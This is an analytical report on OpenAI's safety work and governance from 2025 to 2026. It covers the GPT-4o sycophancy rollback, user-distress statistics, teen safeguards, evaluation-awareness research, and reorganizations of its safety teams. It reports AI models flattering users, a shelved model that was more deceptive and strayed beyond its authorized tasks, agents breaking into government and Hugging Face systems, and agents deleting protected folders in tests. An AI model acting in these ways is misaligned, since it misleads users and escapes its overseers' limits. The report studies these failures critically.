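All of these filters look for content that someone has already defined as harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update's main fault was outside those categories. It made the model sycophantic, meaning the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

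In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to paying too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

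An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can together favor flattery. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 0.3 as much as the main reward, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.95 to 0.87. If a second change favors agreeable replies just as strongly, the effective weight rises to 0.6 and the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.14 to 1.10.

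That is only an illustration, and OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment. Neither of its posts reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it isn't clear how much the thumbs data contributed to the problem.

The evidence from the launch review had been mixed. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, a live comparison with the existing model, seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model before launch said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their impressions but decided to launch since users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

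Events then moved quickly:

- **April 24–25:** OpenAI rolled out the update.
- **April 27:** By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly, and late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage.
- **April 28:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

When it released the update, OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. It also had researchers studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT. But nobody had turned the rule into a launch test, and the research wasn't yet part of the review. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about harm by malicious users, whereas this update affected users who had done nothing wrong. OpenAI's account doesn't name any teams, so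 it is unclear which of the four units, if any, was responsible for the gap.

OpenAI afterward added tests for sycophancy to the review and said that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (stating false things as fact) could now block a launch. It committed to stopping a release on the basis of testers' impressions even if the A/B results were good. It also planned an optional early trial for some releases and promised to announce even subtle updates, since it hadn't announced this one in advance.

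### Users in distress

OpenAI learned from the episode that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work. In October 2025, it published estimates of how often such conversations showed signs of serious trouble. The last column applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users the company reported that month.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
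|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The categories can overlap, so their numbers shouldn't be added together. The numbers are also sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are truly in one of these categories. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag 800 real cases and 999 false ones. That gives an estimate of 0.18%, when the true rate is 0.10%. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the figures considerably.

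More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, reviewing the company's definitions and rating replies. OpenAI claimed that its latest changes had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. When clinicians compared the new GPT-5 model with GPT-4o, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians' test used deliberately difficult cases and a different model as the baseline.

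The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable. Some disagreement is normal in medicine, but it means that many of these replies have no single correct rating, and a model trained toward one standard will give some answers that a competent clinician would reject.

Besides improving training, OpenAI added software around the model. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router in ChatGPT that sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. OpenAI was changing it to use GPT-5 Instant in many cases, because a faster reply could help sooner. Parents who had linked their accounts to a teenager's could receive an alert if the system and trained reviewers found signs of serious self-harm. Safety Engineering's advertisements describe work on this kind of software,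 though OpenAI doesn't credit the unit with either system.

In August 2026, OpenAI combined its protections for younger users in ChatGPT for Teens. The product applies automatically to people who give their age as 13 to 17 and to anyone the system estimates to be under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky, writing for the child safety group Common Sense Media, supported the idea of a separate experience for minors but asked for evidence that the protections worked. The group then tested the product itself, found failures in five key areas and judged it an unacceptable risk, as Bonifacic (2026) reported that October in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

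In a harsher report from November, researchers who posed as children judged 41% of ChatGPT's replies harmful, or 82% when they used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) attributes the report to the "Center for Countering Digital Harm", probably a mistake for the Center for Countering Digital Hate. ChatGPT wrote a "final goodbye" letter for a simulated 13-year-old, and parents almost never received the promised alerts.

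These results are compatible with OpenAI's claimed improvement. The company estimated a change in its ordinary traffic, while the campaigners chose situations in which a failure would be serious, so 41% isn't the share of real teenagers' conversations that go wrong. But safeguards are meant for those situations, and a failure to alert parents is a fault in the product whatever the overall rate.

Some families have sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with ChatGPT contributed to or encouraged harm to their children, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Families of victims of a school shooting in British Columbia have also sued. OpenAI has disputed the families' allegations and says it has continued to strengthen its safety systems. In November 2026, Oregon sued the company, accusing it of endangering children and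 misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety. These are allegations, but litigation can force a company to hand over internal records that it would not publish voluntarily.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) summarized further restrictions that OpenAI had announced on October 30, 2026. ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if a question looked harmless. It would give users of any age less detail about past mass attacks, and it could end a conversation with someone who seemed to be fixating on violence.

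For teenagers, this changes which refusals count as mistakes. Refusing to answer a harmless question about how a lock works used to be over-refusal if the rules allowed an answer. Once the rules forbid the answer, the same refusal counts as correct, and a test of over-refusal will no longer show that a teenager was denied an answer to a harmless question.

### How far test results carry over to real use

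Safe-completions and deliberative alignment did well in OpenAI's tests, but a model may behave differently once people are using it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined six OpenAI models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. This is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that a model will recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

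The explanation seems to be what a model thinks the test is for. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, an agent that meets a warning not to delete a folder might decide that the test measures persistence and delete the folder anyway.

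In these cases the tests made the models look less safe than they were, because agents misread an existing test. In the sycophancy case the test results looked good but the deployed model behaved badly, because the relevant test didn't exist. OpenAI therefore can't correct its laboratory results by a fixed amount in one direction. The study is also about agents at work, so its findings may not apply to a conversation with someone in distress.

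OpenAI researchers proposed a partial remedy in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, they take real conversations with identifying details removed and replace the old model's replies with ones from a new model. The prompts are then as varied as real use and less recognizable as a test. Used before the GPT-4o update, this method would probably have produced many flattering replies, but someone would still have had to check them for flattery. By December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) included deployment simulation among the company's regular methods.

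Data from live products avoids the problem of artificial tests, but outsiders can check only some of it. Users saw the GPT-4o update and its withdrawal, and anyone can download and test gpt-oss-safeguard. Only OpenAI has the conversations behind its estimates of users in distress, and it also wrote the definitions and built the detectors. Its admissions about GPT-4o are fairly credible because they were embarrassing. Its claim of a 65% to 80% improvement needs more support, starting with the number of bad replies that remained.

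The latest figure has the same weakness. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, but Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it gave no baseline. Even a rise from an earlier quarter could reflect a larger number of dangerous users, better detection or a lower threshold for calling the police. OpenAI has promised regular Community Safety Reports on violence prevention, with the first due in early 2027.

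## Reporting and testimony on who led the teams and to whom they answered

OpenAI's accounts of its safety decisions rarely name the people who made them. Most of the public record of who ran Safety Systems comes from journalists, a court case and former employees. Some of it relies on a named spokesperson, and some on a single memo that one reporter saw.

### The leaders in 2024 and 2025

Lilian Weng led Safety Systems when it had the four units, and left OpenAI in November 2024. Zeff's WIRED article *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, took over the post in 2024. Weng and Heidecke both co-wrote the paper on Rule-Based Rewards, which ties the method to the leadership of Safety Systems but not to any one unit.

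OpenAI closed two other safety teams in 2024. Superalignment ended in May, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike complained that products had taken priority over safety, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI as capable as people, ended in October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.

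Little has been reported about where the work of Superalignment and AGI Readiness went. Part of AGI Readiness's work passed to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, according to Fortune (2024), but Brundage didn't say where the other staff were going. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls a team named Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. OpenAI disbanded that team too, in February 2026. A board member later testified that other teams were doing some of the research of both Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Safety Systems may have been one of them, but the published summary of the testimony doesn't name the teams.

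The next known change was in Model Policy, the team that had taken over Human-AI Interaction's policy work. Its head, Andrea Vallone, was to leave at the end of 2025, according to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*. OpenAI spokesperson Kayla Wood confirmed this and said that the team would report directly to Heidecke while the company looked for her replacement. This is one of the best-supported facts about the reporting lines because Wood spoke on the record. Vallone's job makes it more likely that the three training papers had an author who worked on policy.

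### Kolter's testimony

In May 2026, Zico Kolter testified in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter was the board member who chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. About 200 people worked on safety at the company, he said, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), an entry in its live coverage of the trial. He divided them into these groups:

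- Safety Systems worked on guardrails and evaluations.
- Preparedness dealt with the Preparedness Framework.
- Alignment helped train models to act in line with human values.
- Model Policy developed the Model Spec.
- Other teams carried out investigations.

The figure of 200 covers all of these groups, so it gives only an upper limit for Safety Systems. It also depends on who counts as working on safety. It is unclear from the reporter's short summary whether the total includes, for example, an engineer who spends half the week on a content filter.

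Kolter named Model Policy separately from Safety Systems, but OpenAI's job advertisements still placed the team inside Safety Systems in January 2026. Wood's statement fits the advertisements, because a team inside Safety Systems would naturally report to Heidecke when it lost its own leader.

Kolter may have been listing kinds of work for the court rather than describing an organization chart. He also named Preparedness separately, although OpenAI was advertising a Preparedness job under the Safety Systems heading that year. Alternatively, OpenAI may have moved Model Policy out of Safety Systems in early 2026, which would fit the new department label in a later advertisement. A board member's sworn testimony normally deserves more weight than an advertisement, but only on the question the witness was answering. The public evidence is consistent with both explanations.

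### The July 2026 reorganization

Heidecke told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving. In a memo that Zeff saw, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese was a vice president of research and the head of alignment, and would become vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems and reported to Glaese.

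That memo is the only source for Jain's appointment and the exact reporting lines. The rest is better supported because Chen also gave WIRED an on-the-record statement thanking Heidecke and referring to Glaese's leadership "across research and safety". The Next Web published a similar story, but it relied on Zeff's report, so it isn't independent confirmation. Zeff gives no reason for Heidecke's departure, which followed the reorganization, and there is no good evidence that he left in protest.

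The change partly reversed the 2023 split, because Glaese was now in charge of both the safety of current models and the alignment of future ones. The Financial Times published its disputed report that OpenAI had broken up Preparedness the same summer, so the safety teams may also have changed in ways the memo didn't cover.

Jain was still speaking for Safety Systems that autumn. 94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), an October 5 article on the radio station's website, gives Jain's title as head of safety systems, without the word "interim". OpenAI may have made the appointment permanent by then, or a writer may have shortened the title, since the article is a second-hand summary.

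### The case for the merger and the case against it

Chen argued that OpenAI's teams had more trouble coordinating their safety work because the company was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. In a statement to Zeff, Chen said the solution was to give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The argument has some force. Deliberative alignment and safe-completions both change how OpenAI trains a model, so safety researchers need to influence that training while it is happening. A team that first sees a model shortly before launch can test it, add filters or ask for a delay, but by then it is too late to change the training data or the reward.

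The argument against this arrangement is that people inside a research organization find it harder to oppose its plans. The Next Web attributes this view to unnamed critics, who think a safety team has more power to delay or block a product if it reports separately. Leike's resignation is some precedent for the worry. But Leike ran a research team and complained about the priority given to products, which isn't quite the same as complaining that research managers overrule safety staff.

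Suppose testers find, two weeks before a launch, that a model sometimes deletes files a user has told it to keep. If their boss is responsible only for safety, that person has no launch schedule to protect and will probably take the objection to the top executives. If their boss also runs research, someone might have noticed the problem three months earlier, when it was easier to fix. But the same boss could decide the problem is tolerable, and the top executives might never hear about it.

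Both sides can therefore be right about different stages of the work. It is hard to tell how much independence Safety Systems lost, because neither Zeff nor The Next Web names the executive Heidecke reported to before July.

### Who can stop a launch

Under OpenAI's published rules, the head of Safety Systems doesn't have the final decision on a launch. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets out the procedure for the most serious risks:

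1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs.
2. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
3. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chaired, oversees the decision.

OpenAI (2025) said in an update on its voluntary commitments for that year's Paris summit that the committee oversees major model releases generally. The company had announced in September 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

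This arrangement is older than the July merger. In 2025, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Neither Chen's statement nor Zeff's account of the memo mentions a change to these powers.

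The merger is therefore most likely to affect the information that reaches the decision-makers. The Safety Advisory Group can only weigh a problem if somebody has tested for it and described it candidly. Safety Systems does much of that testing, and its head now reports to an executive who is also responsible for research.

The second version of the framework is also limited to tracking three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model could stay below the thresholds for all three and still lie to its users. Since the GPT-4o rollback, however, OpenAI had also treated deception as a reason to block a launch.

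That was roughly what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 28, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. 94.5 WPTI noted that OpenAI agents had exceeded their instructions before, including by getting into US government websites without permission.

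The decision is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' argument. Safety Systems had been under a research executive for over two months when OpenAI held back a major model because of safety tests. The group's earlier place in the company had not guaranteed that concerns from testing would stop a release either. In 2025, when Heidecke ran Safety Systems, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' misgivings.

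However, the public accounts don't identify who made the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain gave the explanation, but may have been describing a choice by Altman, Glaese or the board. The accounts also don't show whether anyone in research wanted to go ahead. If research managers had pressed for a launch and safety staff had prevailed, that would be much better evidence of independence than a decision everybody agreed on.

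The timing also gives little support to Chen's argument. OpenAI shelved the model shortly before its planned release, so the final check worked, but earlier involvement had not prevented the problem. This may not be a fair test of the merger, which was only a few months old, and much of the work on the model may have come before it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the same week as Chen's memo, while acknowledging that the model showed worrying forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models, Zeff reported. By September, OpenAI had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of misaligned behavior. Astra may have behaved worse than GPT-5.6. OpenAI may also have raised its standards after an incident, reported later in July, in which its agents got onto the internet and broke into databases at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Either explanation would have little to do with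 whom Jain reported to.

### The departures of October 2026

David Robinson announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. He ran safety transparency, one function within Safety Systems, and worked in its Trustworthy AI team, according to the Chinese-language article *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (程, 2026). Some news reports called him OpenAI's "safety lead", which wrongly suggests that he was Jain's predecessor. Trustworthy AI is another team with no direct counterpart among the four units of 2024.

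Robinson's group wrote system cards, the documents in which OpenAI describes a new model's training, test results, safeguards and remaining risks. He was also the main drafter of the second Preparedness Framework, so he knew both the written rules for launches and what OpenAI told the public about how it had applied them.

His criticism was about culture more than organization. LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and describing "perpetual sprints" and a habit of trial and error. He considered the Hugging Face break-in typical of the industry. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, which have backup systems so that one person's mistake doesn't become a disaster. He thought new rules and laws would not be enough. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at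 OpenAI, according to Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That reply doesn't address the complaint about pace. Chen had made a similar observation in the July memo, writing that shorter release cycles were making safety work harder to coordinate. Chen responded by moving the safety teams closer to research, while Robinson thought the sprint from one launch to the next was itself the problem. If Robinson is right, a new reporting line can help only if it also gives safety staff more time.

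OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, by the time Robinson's essay appeared. It isn't clear that any of them belonged to Safety Systems. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they call themselves "safety and alignment employees" and describe their projects without naming their teams. Korbak and Balesni had studied whether people can detect a model's bad behavior by reading its chain of thought. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Some of this work sounds like that of the alignment group, which Kolter listed separately.

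The two accounts of the firings conflict. According to 程, who cites the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's internal investigation found that the three had shared sensitive information, including details of the company's infrastructure, with an outside AI safety organization. The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

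Korbak and colleagues reply that they believe their outside contacts were within the scope of their jobs. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluation group, during the Hugging Face investigation, when OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work. Balesni had checked with managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang's case instead concerned an executive's email, which Wang had been given access to for recruiting. Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Without the investigation's findings or the company's rules at the time, outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

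The three sent their letter to the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee, among others, and warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak up. That fear matters for the dispute over the merger because both bodies depend on staff to report problems. The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. In mid-November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organizations. The assessors can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.
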